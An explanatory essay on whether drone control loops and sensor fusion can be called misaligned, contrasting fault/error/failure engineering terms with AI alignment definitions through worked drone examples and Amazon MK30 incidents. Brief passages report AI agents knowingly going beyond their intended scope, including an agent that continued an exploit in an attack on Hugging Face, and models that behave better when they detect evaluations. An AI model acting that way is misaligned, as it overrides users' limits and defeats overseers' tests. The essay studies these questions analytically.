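# Can low-level control components be misaligned? Alignment concepts applied to navigation, sensor fusion and stabilization

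## What low-level control components do, and what misalignment means

Low-level control components are the parts of an aircraft, spacecraft, car or robot that estimate the machine's position and motion, or keep it on a target, without choosing its purpose. Examples include the software that merges a car's GPS and wheel-speed readings and the control loop that keeps a quadcopter level. Engineers usually describe problems in these parts as malfunctions or wrong requirements. AI safety researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what people wanted from it, and some writers extend the term to parts within a system. It is unclear whether the term fits parts this simple or adds anything to the engineers' vocabulary.

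Suppose a delivery drone is required to fly 60 meters above the ground to stay clear of trees, but it flies at 45 meters instead. When a gust moves it a few centimeters, it returns straight to that height. The altitude controller is doing its own job well, but the flight is dangerous. One engineer might call the drone faulty, while another might say that nothing in the controller is broken and that "misaligned" is the better word, because the controller steadily holds the drone at a height that defeats the purpose of the flight. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing how the controller works, where the 45-meter target came from, and what "misaligned" means.

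### The layers of a drone

A drone's software is a stack of components, each passing a command to the one below. PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, is a convenient example because its developers document every layer. The table follows the chain in *Overview of multicopter control from sensors to motors*, by PX4 maintainers Grob and Bresciani (2020).

| Layer | What comes in | What goes out | Updates per second |
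|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The mission: waypoints and heights | Position setpoints | Far fewer than the layers below |
| State estimator | Readings from motion sensors, barometer, compass and GPS | Estimated position, speed and attitude | 100 for the main calculation |
| Position loop | Position setpoint, estimated position and speed | Tilt command and total thrust | About 100 |
| Attitude loop | Tilt command, estimated attitude | Rotation-rate command | About 250 |
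| Rate loop | Rotation-rate command, gyroscope reading | Torque command | 800 |
| Mixer | Torque and thrust commands | A separate command for each motor | Same as the rate loop |

A setpoint is the value a controller has to reach or hold, and attitude is the drone's orientation in space. The state estimator performs sensor fusion, which means it combines several sensor readings with a prediction into one state estimate. PX4 does this with a Kalman filter. The estimate is a set of numbers that all loops below the planner use as the drone's actual condition.

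The estimator and rate-loop figures are the defaults that Grob and Bresciani give, and the position and attitude-loop figures are approximate. According to PX4, a module generally runs when it receives a new message, and most motion-sensor drivers sample 1,000 times a second and publish data 250 times a second, so each loop runs at roughly the rate at which the data it needs arrives. By contrast, almost everything in ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, runs at 400 updates a second, according to a reply in the forum thread *What is the EKF3 publishing frequency and PIDs loops frequency*.

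Suppose wind pushes the drone east of its path. The position loop converts the distance off course into a target westward speed, then converts the difference between the target and current speeds into an acceleration, say 4 meters per second squared. A multicopter can accelerate sideways only by tilting, so the loop converts the acceleration into a tilt of about 22 degrees, the angle at which the thrust both supports the drone's weight and provides that acceleration. The attitude loop compares this angle with the estimated tilt and commands a rotation rate. The rate loop compares that rate with the gyroscope reading and commands a torque, which the mixer divides among the motors. When one controller sets another's setpoint, engineers call the slower one that sets it the outer loop and the faster one that follows it the inner loop.

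No component below the planner represents the parcel, the customer or the trees. In some flight modes PX4 bypasses the position loop, and the attitude and rate loops work the same way as before, whatever purpose the new commands serve.

### Feedback, and what the error leaves out

Each loop works by feedback. It computes an error

e = r − y

where r is the setpoint and y is the estimated value of the quantity, and it issues a command that shrinks the error. The simplest rule makes the command proportional to the error. With a setpoint of 60 meters, an estimate of 57 and a gain of 1 per second, the command is to climb at 3 meters per second; at 59 meters it has fallen to 1. PX4's position controller is of this kind, as PX4's *Controller Diagrams* explains, with a cap on the speed it may command.

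A proportional rule alone falls short when a steady force acts on the machine. If the parcel is heavier than the tuning allowed for, the drone needs extra thrust all the time, and a proportional rule produces extra thrust only while some error remains. The drone would therefore settle with a permanent error. A proportional-integral law cures this by adding up past error:

u(t) = K<sub>p</sub> e(t) + K<sub>i</sub> ∫ e(τ) dτ

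u is the command, K<sub>p</sub> and K<sub>i</sub> are gains that an engineer chooses, and the integral runs from the start of the flight to the present. While any error persists, the integral keeps growing and changing the command, so the command can hold steady only once the error is zero. PX4's controller for speed uses this law plus a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. It also limits the integral, which would otherwise keep growing whenever the motors were already at full thrust.

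So a well-tuned loop brings y to r. It does not follow that the drone is at the right height. Let h be the true height and b the bias in the estimate, so that y = h + b. When the error reaches zero, h = r − b. If the mission needs a height h*, the drone misses it by

h − h* = (r − h*) − b

The drone can miss its intended height because the setpoint is wrong or because the altitude estimate is biased, and neither fault appears in the error e. The drone at 45 meters may have a setpoint of 45 and an accurate altimeter, or a setpoint of 60 and an altimeter that reads 15 meters too high. In both cases e is zero, and better tuning would only hold the drone more tightly at the wrong height.

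### What "misaligned" can mean

Alignment in the narrow sense, which researchers call intent alignment, means that a system is trying to do what its operator wants. Such a system can still do harm through ignorance or clumsiness. Intent alignment applies to the altitude loop only if the loop tries to do something, and many people would deny that it does.

The wide sense, goal-relation alignment, concerns only how pursuing one goal affects another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) calls two goals aligned if acting on one contributes to achieving the other, misaligned if it jeopardizes the other, and irrelevant if it makes no difference. The paper applies this to the subsystems of a single owner as well as to separate people and firms, and it counts a thermostat as having a goal. It also says that aligned goals can become misaligned when circumstances change.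 By this standard, the goal of holding an altitude of 45 meters is misaligned with a delivery over tall trees and aligned with one over an empty field, though the controller's code is the same in both cases.

In the wide sense, we can clearly judge whether a part is misaligned only after someone has specified its target. If the altimeter reads 15 meters too high and the setpoint is 60 meters, the loop's equations are consistent with two targets. One is a true height of 60 meters, which would serve the mission, and the other is an altimeter reading of 60 meters, which in this case would wreck it.

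AI researchers also distinguish outer from inner alignment in systems that people train instead of programming by hand. Developers write down an objective, such as a reward to maximize, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines outer alignment as the match between the written objective and what the developers want, and inner alignment as the match between the written objective and the one the trained system pursues. In the paper's example, developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a maze with blue doors.

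A trained altitude controller could go wrong in either way. If the developers reward it for staying near 45 meters when the route needs 60, that is an outer alignment failure. If they reward it for staying 60 meters above the ground but train it only over flat land, it may learn to stay 60 meters above its take-off point and then fly into a hill. That resembles an inner alignment failure, although Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term for trained systems that internally search for options that score well on some objective. A small controller may not perform such a search.

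Inner and outer loops are nested controllers in a running machine, whereas inner and outer alignment describe steps between what a developer wants and what a trained system does. The two pairs of terms are unrelated. For example, a hand-written attitude controller is an inner loop, but it raises no question of inner alignment because nobody trained it.

### Fault, error, failure

Engineers have their own vocabulary for a component that does harm, and it is more exact than the everyday word "faulty". Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a chain of three terms. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, whether hidden inside it or visible to its users, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, established or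 supposed, of the error. ("Error" in this sense is not the e of the feedback equation, which is a normal working quantity.)

A fault can stay dormant for years, and many errors never reach a component's output, because redundancy catches them or the system never uses the corrupted value. When an error reaches the output, the component has failed, and its failure is an external fault for any component that depends on it. PX4's documentation describes a common example on fixed-wing drones, where poor altitude tracking often comes from a problem in the pitch control one level down.

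Avižienis and colleagues define correct service as service that fulfills the system's function, not just its written specification. A component can therefore meet its specification and still fail, because the specification described the function badly. They concede that this makes some failures "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognize a failure only by its consequences. The altitude loop at 45 meters can be such a failure, so the engineering vocabulary already covers a component that does exactly what its specification requires and still endangers the flight.

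Comparing a component with its specification gives three possible diagnoses. In a malfunction, the component does not meet its specification, as when an altimeter with a stated accuracy of one meter reads 15 meters too high. In a specification error, the component meets its specification, but the specification is wrong for the system's purpose, as when the requirements set a cruise height of 45 meters on a route with 50-meter trees. In a violated assumption, the specification suits the conditions it was written for, but the system no longer operates in those conditions. For example, a drone flies at 60 meters over a route that was clear when engineers mapped it but now has a crane on it.

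Avižienis and colleagues would classify many violated assumptions as specification faults, since their list of such faults includes "unwarranted assumptions". The separate label is still useful because a wrong requirement has to be rewritten, whereas if an assumption was originally sound, the system needs a way to detect in flight that it no longer holds.

Two accidents with Amazon's MK30 delivery drone show how the diagnoses apply to real machines and can overlap. On December 16, 2024, two MK30s at a test range in Oregon cut power to their propellers in mid-air, one at 217 feet (66 meters) and the other at 183 feet (56 meters). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", as quoted in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. According to Bloomberg's reporting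 in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), false readings from the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance to the ground, led the software to register a landing and shut the motors down.

The update introduced the fault, the false altitude was the error, and the altitude system failed when it passed that value on, so its diagnosis is malfunction. The shutdown rule, however, presumably met its specification by stopping the motors once a landing was registered. The earlier MK27 also had two switches that closed on contact with the ground, and it needed two of its three sensors to agree before it registered a landing, one of Bloomberg's sources said. If the MK30 relied on the lidar alone, its shutdown rule was arguably a specification error. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that the older sensors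 would have prevented the accident. Bloomberg also blamed rain for confusing the lidar, which would add a violated assumption to the diagnosis, but the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

On October 1, 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones struck the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that workers had raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00 that morning and that the first drone hit it at 9:49. That drone's last broadcast altitude was about 200 feet, as its flight plan required. This looks like a violated assumption, since the height loop held an altitude that would have been correct if the crane had not been there. However, the crane operator put the impacts at 150 to 165 feet, which complicates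 that interpretation. One could also argue that a flight plan for a growing city should allow for cranes, which would make the collision a specification error.

People who agree on these facts can still disagree about what "misaligned" means. Some think a system can be misaligned only if it tries to do something or knows something about what people want. On this view, an altitude loop can be faulty or badly specified, but not misaligned. Others think any part with a target can be misaligned with the whole it serves. A third group treats safety and alignment as properties of the whole system in its surroundings, and thinks it is a mistake to look for either in a part. The three groups disagree about whether a feedback controller has a goal of its own, what can be learned from accidents, how errors spread between components, whether guarantees about the parts are enough to guarantee the whole,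 and whether training a controller makes a difference.

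## The view that only a system that tries or knows can be misaligned

The view that a system must try or know something to be misaligned draws on a 2018 definition by the AI researcher Paul Christiano and on a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. On this view, calling the 45-meter altitude loop misaligned would put it in the same class as an AI agent that breaks rules it understands.

### Christiano's definition

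Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He compares A to a human assistant doing their best for H, who may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a bad side effect and still be aligned. Learning more about H would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned, because Christiano uses "aligned" to describe motives, not knowledge or ability.

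Suppose A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned because it is trying to do what H wants, even though it is wrong about what that is. This standard is demanding for a machine, because A needs some internal representation of H and H's wishes to try to do what H wants.

Christiano kept the term narrow because a broader definition would include problems that he thought were much less urgent and would likely need totally different techniques. He accepted that a broader definition was also defensible. In the discussion that followed, he said he should not have used a definition to rank research by urgency, but he still wanted to study the problem of motive separately from the others.

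### Misalignment and mistakes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for highly capable AI. It groups risks into four areas, which can overlap, by the kind of remedy each needs. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes such harm unknowingly. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The other two areas are misuse, in which a user asks for the harm, and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems.

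Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so Shah and colleagues expect that making AI systems more capable, which many people are already working on, will do much to reduce them. They also expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones, so they leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper. This does not imply that mistakes in flight software are minor, because the paper is concerned only with harm large enough to significantly damage humanity, and an airliner crash is far smaller than that.

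Where more assurance is needed, they suggest keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, deploying it in stages, or using a shield, a system that checks each action before it takes effect. Their example of a shield is part of the cooling system in Google's data centers. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes that system in detail. Every five minutes, the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use, and picks the actions that use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It discards low-confidence actions. The local control system then checks the chosen actions against its own constraints before carrying them out. If the AI violates a constraint, control automatically passes to a neutral state, and human operators can take over at any time. The system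 cut energy use by about 30 percent on average, even though its designers gave up some energy savings by restricting it to a narrow operating range.

A drone could have a similar shield that rejects any altitude setpoint below 60 meters, such as 45. But if the altimeter read 15 meters too high, a shield that relied on the same altimeter would still let the drone fly at 45 meters.

### Applying the definitions to a stabilizer

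Both definitions can be tested on a stabilizer such as the drone's attitude loop, though neither was meant for one. The loop, like everything else below the planner, has no representation of an operator, a wish or an injury.

Under Christiano's definition, the loop therefore cannot be trying to do what its operator wants. A disloyal assistant would also fail this test, but it would have some other aim, and it is disputed whether a feedback controller has any aim. Christiano wrote that alignment becomes hard to talk about at very low levels of capability, and that the question may not be meaningful for an assistant that cannot recognize or communicate with its operator. On this reading, the loop is neither aligned nor misaligned, and its failures can only reflect missing knowledge or ability.

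In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano called a system "misaligned if it's not trying to do what we want it to do." Taken literally, this definition is an exception to the view, because it would count even something that isn't trying to do anything, such as a brick, as misaligned.

DeepMind's categories can be applied to three crashes, one for each of the engineering diagnoses:

- **Malfunction:** A faulty sensor puts the attitude estimate off by 5 degrees while the drone is flying without its position loop. The attitude loop levels the estimate, so the drone itself leans by 5 degrees. It accelerates sideways at about 0.86 meters per second squared and, ignoring air resistance, drifts 11 meters in five seconds and hits a wall.
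- **Specification error:** The requirements give gains suited to an empty drone. With a heavy parcel on board, each correction overshoots by more than the last, until the drone flips over.
- **Violated assumption:** The loop was designed for four working propellers. One breaks in flight, and the loop keeps demanding thrust that the damaged propeller cannot supply.

No user asked for these crashes, so they are not misuse. Each took seconds and involved a single drone, so they are not structural risks. They would be misalignment only if the loop knew that it was causing harm, but it had no information about the sensor fault, the parcel's weight, the broken propeller, walls or bystanders. The crashes are therefore mistakes. Any other crash caused by this loop would also be a mistake, because the loop has no way to represent harm.

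Shah and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI systems that break a task into nested subproblems. A system working on a deeply nested part may lack information about the goals and constraints of the whole task. They class the resulting errors as mistakes. The attitude loop may likewise lack information about the goals and constraints of the larger task it serves.

Capable AI agents leave investigators more evidence. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has catalogued 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. One of the two scores in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* measures how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond its intended scope. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an agent that took part in OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent wrote that the exploit was "outside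 intended scope" but that it should continue, because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. An attitude loop's flight log could show the wrong tilt, but it could not contain a statement like this.

### Why the distinction matters in practice

The best argument for the narrow view is that a component unaware it is causing harm needs different remedies from a system that knows it is. Standard engineering remedies can fail against a system that responds strategically to them.

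Consider redundancy. Suppose an altimeter gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 1,000. If a drone carries three altimeters and uses the middle reading, it can be misled only when at least two fail on the same flight. If they fail independently, each with probability p, the chance of this is

3p² − 2p³

or about 3 in a million. Three copies of an AI system with the same unwanted aim would give no such protection, because they could all act on it at once. Simple parts can also fail together if they share a flaw, so the absence of strategy does not guarantee independence.

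If a drone completes 3,000 test flights without a failure, engineers can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided that the tests resemble real flights and the drone behaves the same way in both. The attitude loop's inputs are angles, which do not indicate whether a flight is a test. An engineer could write a stabilizer that detected a test bench and performed better there, but then the engineer, not the stabilizer, would be deceiving the testers.

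AI models can detect signs of a test in their inputs. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models further on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that awareness of being evaluated can make a model look safer than it is.

Shah and colleagues therefore borrow from computer security and treat a misaligned AI as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring what it does. These measures would not help with an attitude control loop with the wrong gains. Conversely, a long record of passed tests could give false confidence in an agent that behaves well only when it detects a test.

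Investigators therefore need to know why a system did something harmful. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a bad action alone does not prove misalignment, since a model may have had benign reasons for it. If the model was deliberately subverting its developers, it would get around a simple text filter, so the developers would need more robust and expensive measures. METR wants AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For a stabilizer, engineers can examine the inputs, code and requirements directly.

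Großmann gives another reason not to infer misalignment from harm. If every bad outcome counts as evidence of misalignment, the term becomes a catch-all for failure that nobody can test independently. He wants people to fix the intended target in advance and judge the system against it. This only partly supports the narrow view, because people can also fix a target in advance for a simple component. For example, they can check whether a drone meets a requirement to fly at 60 meters without asking whether its altitude loop knows anything.

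### Is there a test for trying or knowing?

One objection is that there is no agreed test for whether a simple machine tries or knows. Christiano called his own definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear how to apply words such as "intention" and "motive" to an AI. He also thought it was a mistake to equate a system's motives with its training objective. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but that does not mean people are motivated to maximize it.

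Defenders can reply that a vague boundary still leaves clear cases. An assistant who learns that H prefers oranges will stop buying apples. The attitude loop's only evidence of what its operator wants is the tilt command, which it follows even when the operator has obviously made a mistake. This is good evidence that the loop is not trying to do what its operator wants, but it does not show that the loop isn't trying to do anything. If holding a commanded tilt counts as trying, a loop that follows a mistaken command may be trying to do something the operator does not want.

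Shah and colleagues give "know" a broad technical meaning. In their more precise definition, a system is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. The system does not have to be able to explain this factor, and researchers might detect it by training a probe, a small program that reads the system's internal signals. If an AI jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral, the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment, because the reason for the harm lies outside the system.

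The three drone crashes are still mistakes by this standard, because the sensor fault, the parcel's weight and the broken propeller all lie outside the loop. But the definition also covers errors in training data and rewards. Suppose developers train a stabilizer with a reward for staying level, and it learns not to lean far enough into a strong wind. The reward is an intrinsic reason, so the stabilizer could count as misaligned even though it has no representation of operators or harm. The claim that every stabilizer failure is a mistake therefore holds for the hand-written loop, but it extends to trained stabilizers only if "know" has its ordinary meaning.

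### Systematic harm without knowledge

Another objection is that a part can cause harm systematically without knowing anything. If the requirements set the cruise height too low, at 45 meters, the altitude loop will fly too low on every trip. Three copies of the loop would all hold 45 meters, and each would pass a test against its specification. Neither better tuning nor a more capable loop would help. The word "mistake" describes this behavior poorly because it suggests an occasional slip.

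The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI system as misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole. The system does not have to know about the conflict, so this definition fits low-level control components better than one that requires trying or knowing. Whether an altitude loop counts as an AI system is a separate question, but the report shows that the narrower definition is not standard across AI safety.

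Defenders of the narrow view can answer that systematic harm is not the same as strategic harm. Testing the whole drone over its real route would reveal the problem. Engineers could then correct the setpoint, and nothing in the loop would counteract the change. This is a good answer about remedies, but "mistake" is too broad to guide repairs on its own, so defenders still need the engineers' three diagnoses.

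DeepMind's broader meaning of "know" also makes it hard to treat identical failures alike. Suppose one drone flies at 45 meters because an engineer entered that setpoint, and another does so because developers rewarded its controller for staying near that height. Only the trained controller clearly counts as misaligned, although the flights are identical. Defenders could accept this result, since engineers would start the repair with a requirement in one case and a reward in the other. If they instead returned to the ordinary meaning of "know" and called both failures mistakes, they would probably have to say the same of software that rejects a disproportionate number of loan applications from minority groups, which Shah and colleagues give as an example of misalignment.

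## The view that any part with a target can be misaligned with the whole

Other writers judge a part by how its target affects the rest of the system, not by what information the part has. On this view, the hand-set altitude loop and the trained one are equally misaligned if flying at 45 meters endangers the delivery. Much of the thinking behind this view concerns advanced AI agents, and only some of it applies to a loop with two gains.

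### Why parts work at cross purposes

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) study agents that are part of the world they act on and are themselves made of parts. One problem they describe is subsystem alignment, which means ensuring that the parts do not work against each other or optimize for goals that nobody intended. They give three reasons why parts end up in conflict: subgoals, pointers and search.

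Splitting a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to do it. However, an agent that builds houses should not create a sub-agent that cares only about stairs, since it might put the staircase in the middle of the kitchen if that were the best place for the stairs. Demski and Garrabrant want the sub-agent to care about stairs only in the context of houses, so that its subgoal "points back" to the main goal. A drone's position loop has no such link to the main goal. In a gale, it will hold the drone over a waypoint for as long as the command stands, even if that uses up the charge the drone needs to fly home. Something outside the loop has to provide the link, such as a planner that abandons the waypoint when the battery runs low.

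Giving a part the whole goal would not help, because a system that builds houses would then contain a second house builder. The part has to solve a smaller problem, and it often works on a stand-in for what matters. In discussing pointers, Demski and Garrabrant ask how to get a subsystem to do X instead of convincing the wider system that it is doing X. A simple control loop can miss X in a similar way without deceiving anyone. Suppose a drone's altimeter works by air pressure, and the propellers lower the pressure around it. Extra thrust then raises the altitude reading before the drone has climbed, and the loop stops the drone below the intended height.

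Search causes conflict when designers do not know how to solve a problem and have a program search many possible solutions. If the space of solutions is rich enough, the program may find one that pursues its own aim. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a search for something that makes pizza might produce an optimizer that enjoys kneading dough. A program that tunes an altitude loop also searches, but it only picks values for two gains, so it cannot produce a controller with a new aim. Trained controllers can have thousands of adjustable numbers, so the argument may apply to them.

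Demski and Garrabrant say that subsystem alignment "might not be that difficult" for parts that humans design entirely. They worry more about cases where designers have split a problem up as far as they can and must then rely on trial and error. A hand-written stabilizer is therefore one of their easier cases, though designers can still give two simple parts conflicting targets.

### Vertical and horizontal alignment

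Chin and colleagues distinguish vertical alignment, between a part's goal and the higher-level goal it serves, from horizontal alignment, between the goals of different parts. A delivery driver who steals the truck is vertically misaligned with the company. Two managers are horizontally misaligned if one lays off staff to cut costs while the other hires to raise output. Goals need to align only where they interact, so a driver's goal of learning the guitar after work doesn't need to align with the company's goals.

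A part's vertical alignment can change while the part stays the same. In Chin and colleagues' example, bad weather closes a road, and the company must give the driver a new subgoal because the old one no longer serves timely, affordable delivery. The crane collision in Arizona fits this pattern because the drone's planned altitude served the delivery until workers raised the crane.

Horizontal misalignment can make two control loops fight. Suppose one altitude loop holds a drone 60 meters above its take-off point, and engineers add another that holds it 60 meters above the ground directly below. Both loops add up past error, they have equal gains, and the motors respond to the sum of their commands. Over flat land the two targets are the same. The drone then flies over a plateau 10 meters higher than the take-off point and settles halfway between the targets, 65 meters above take-off and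 55 meters above the plateau. The errors are

e<sub>1</sub> = 60 − 65 = −5 and e<sub>2</sub> = 60 − 55 = 5

The commands cancel, so the drone appears to fly steadily. But the first loop's downward command and the second loop's upward command both keep growing. If the second loop reaches its limit first, the drone sinks until the first loop's error is zero. It is then 60 meters above the take-off point but only 50 meters above the plateau, level with the tops of 50-meter trees.

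Each loop meets its own specification, so testing either one alone would not reveal the conflict, and neither would testing both over flat land. Engineers can prevent the conflict by letting only one loop control the drone's height at a time.

Loops with different jobs can also conflict when they share motors. Suppose the altitude loop commands an average of 90 percent thrust to lift a heavy parcel, while the attitude loop commands 20 points more on the left and 20 less on the right to correct a tilt. The left motors would have to run at 110 percent and the right motors at 70. If the mixer caps the left motors at 100 percent, the average falls to 85 percent and the difference between the sides falls from 40 points to 30, so both the lift and the tilt correction are weaker than commanded. With a light parcel that needs only 50 percent thrust, the commands would be 70 and 30 percent, both within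 the motors' range.

According to Chin and colleagues, setting the goals is trivial when a single entity runs all the parts, because it can choose its own subgoals and configure its parts to match. A drone operator can change a setpoint from 45 to 60 meters with one command, whereas a company cannot reprogram a dishonest driver. But they add that it is not trivial to choose subgoals that serve the higher goal. The operator still has to discover that 45 meters is too low, or that two control loops are working against each other over the plateau.

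### When one part outpaces another

Demski and Garrabrant also want agents to be robust to relative scale, meaning that the design does not depend on the parts being similarly powerful. They imagine an agent with one subsystem that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable, it may fool the first to make its own results look better. A real example comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake data and another learns to tell it from real data. If one network becomes too strong, training can fail because neither has anything left to learn from.

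Nested control loops depend on relative speed in a similar way. Suppose a drone is a distance x off its path and drifting at speed v, and its position loop commands an acceleration of

a = −K<sub>p</sub> x − K<sub>d</sub> v

The attitude loop produces this acceleration by tilting the drone, but with a lag of τ seconds (the time it takes to close about 63 percent of the gap). In this simple model, the drone settles on its path only if

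τ < K<sub>d</sub> / K<sub>p</sub>

With K<sub>p</sub> = 1 and K<sub>d</sub> = 2, the lag can be up to 2 seconds, so an attitude loop with a lag of 0.25 seconds works well. If an engineer makes the position loop ten times as fast, K<sub>p</sub> becomes 100 and K<sub>d</sub> becomes 20. The limit drops to 0.2 seconds, so the same attitude loop makes the drone swing more and more widely.

Speeding up one part has made the whole drone unsafe because one loop cannot keep up with the other. "Misaligned" describes this failure poorly, since both loops still serve the same target.

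The inequality is a small piece of theory relating a higher level to a lower one. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit thinks such theory is missing for agents. In an interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), he said that game theory works well for agents on the same level, such as people or companies, but that nothing similarly good describes an agent whose parts are also agents. He made the same complaint later that year in *Hierarchical Agency*, a written dialogue with the AI model Claude. By contrast, engineers who work on nested loops can calculate whether an inner loop will keep up, although they cannot use that calculation to determine whether the path itself is safe.

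### Misaligned actions in robots

Robotics researchers have applied the word "misalignment" to low-level behavior. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) discusses robots that take instructions in ordinary language and do many different jobs. It calls a robot misaligned if its behavior violates the values of the people it affects or of society, even though its user meant no harm. This definition concerns what the robot should do rather than what it is able to do.

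They find misalignment at three levels. Reasoning misalignment is a fault in the plan, as when a robot works out how to turn off a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. Action misalignment occurs when the plan looks right but the low-level behavior violates people's preferences. For example, a robot told to pick up a bag of chips may grip it hard enough to crush the chips. In reasoning-action misalignment, the robot's stated reasoning and its behavior disagree, or it does the right thing for the wrong reasons.

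A delivery drone could show action misalignment by setting a parcel down on the correct doorstep at 3 meters per second. That is equivalent to dropping it from about 46 centimeters, which could break a jar inside. The planner chose the right place, and the descent loop held the speed it was given. The other two levels are harder to find in an ordinary drone, because its planner outputs waypoints but no reasons for them.

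This supports the wide view only in part. Sinha and colleagues call the robot's behavior misaligned, but they do not say that the grip controller is misaligned with the robot. They also classify collisions, dropped objects and excessive force on people separately, as physical safety problems. Under this division, a drone that hits a tree at 45 meters would have a physical safety problem, while one that breaks a customer's jar might be misaligned.

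Sinha and colleagues come closer to the problem of conflicting parts when they discuss robots with a high-level planner and low-level controllers. Mismatches in timing or in how the layers represent the world can cause unsafe behavior that neither layer would produce alone. But Sinha and colleagues treat this as a system design problem, not as a kind of misalignment.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, later first author on the DeepMind paper about misalignment and mistakes, objected to the idea of competing sub-agents in a comment on *Subsystem Alignment* by abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018). That post, on the forum LessWrong, was an earlier version of the argument. Shah thought it assumed that sub-agents would have long-term goals. He suggested that a part could instead pursue a subgoal for a limited time, with a limited set of actions, or using only normal strategies. For example, when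 he writes a post, he tries to write a good one and does not usually think about how it serves his overall goals, but he does not recheck every word to make it as good as possible.

An altitude loop already works within limits like these. It can only command more or less thrust, and it responds to present and past error without planning ahead. A sub-agent that optimizes only for stairs might take the timber meant for the roof, but an altitude loop cannot form a plan against the rest of the drone.

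Nobody in the thread answered Shah directly. In a reply to another commenter, Garrabrant called it "pretty unrealistic" that a part the programmers put in would gain too much power while stably optimizing what they had asked for. He thought such a system was much more likely to go off in a random direction. *Embedded Agency* also concedes that it is unrealistic to treat its imagined agent's two subsystems as separate agents with their own goals.

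Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked whether subsystem alignment covered ordinary engineered components or only intelligent ones. Nostalgebraist argued that engineers can often handle a mismatch between a component's target and the real goal by restricting the component's output, and gave the example of one of their own models, which could only choose which items to show a user, so little could go wrong even if a superhuman AI replaced it. David Manheim replied that the problem arises because designers cannot pass the full objective to a subsystem, whether it is "really smart or really dumb."

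Manheim's reply fits the altitude loop well, since nobody can program into it everything that matters about a delivery. Restricting the loop's output is also harder than restricting a list of items on a screen, because the strong torque a drone needs to recover from a gust could flip it over if applied at the wrong moment.

Shah's objection therefore counts against the idea that simple parts are adversaries, but it does not refute the wider view that any part with a target can be misaligned with the whole. The two altitude loops over the plateau have no long-term goals, but they still work against each other. Whether correcting an error amounts to having a goal remains an open question, and the answer depends partly on whether this kind of control counts as optimization.

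### Does every bad setpoint count?

Critics could say that on this view "misaligned" just means "badly set". If a typing error changed an altitude loop's target from 60 meters to 45, the loop would count as misaligned, even though the error is only clerical.

Under Chin and colleagues' definition, a control loop with an imperfect setpoint is misaligned when the error endangers the delivery. Smaller errors don't count, because the definition requires only "sufficient" alignment. If 60 meters would be high enough and the drone flies at 63, it wastes a little energy but still delivers the parcel, so the loop's target helps to achieve the higher goal.

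They also distinguish misalignment from other failures. In their framework, staying in control requires an ability to set and change goals, a working control loop, enough capacity to counter disturbances, and aligned subgoals. A drone with a failed altimeter has a control loop failure, and one with motors too weak for its parcel lacks capacity, but neither has to be misaligned.

| Case | Relation between the goals | Engineers' diagnosis |
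|---|---|---|
| Setpoint of 45 meters over 50-meter trees | Misaligned | Specification error |
| Setpoint of 63 meters where 60 would do | Aligned, but slightly wasteful | None |
| Crane raised on a route that was clear | Aligned at first, then misaligned | Violated assumption |
| Parcel heavier than the drone was designed for | Aligned, but the drone lacks capacity | Violated assumption |
| Two altitude loops over a plateau | Misaligned with each other | Specification error in the combined design |

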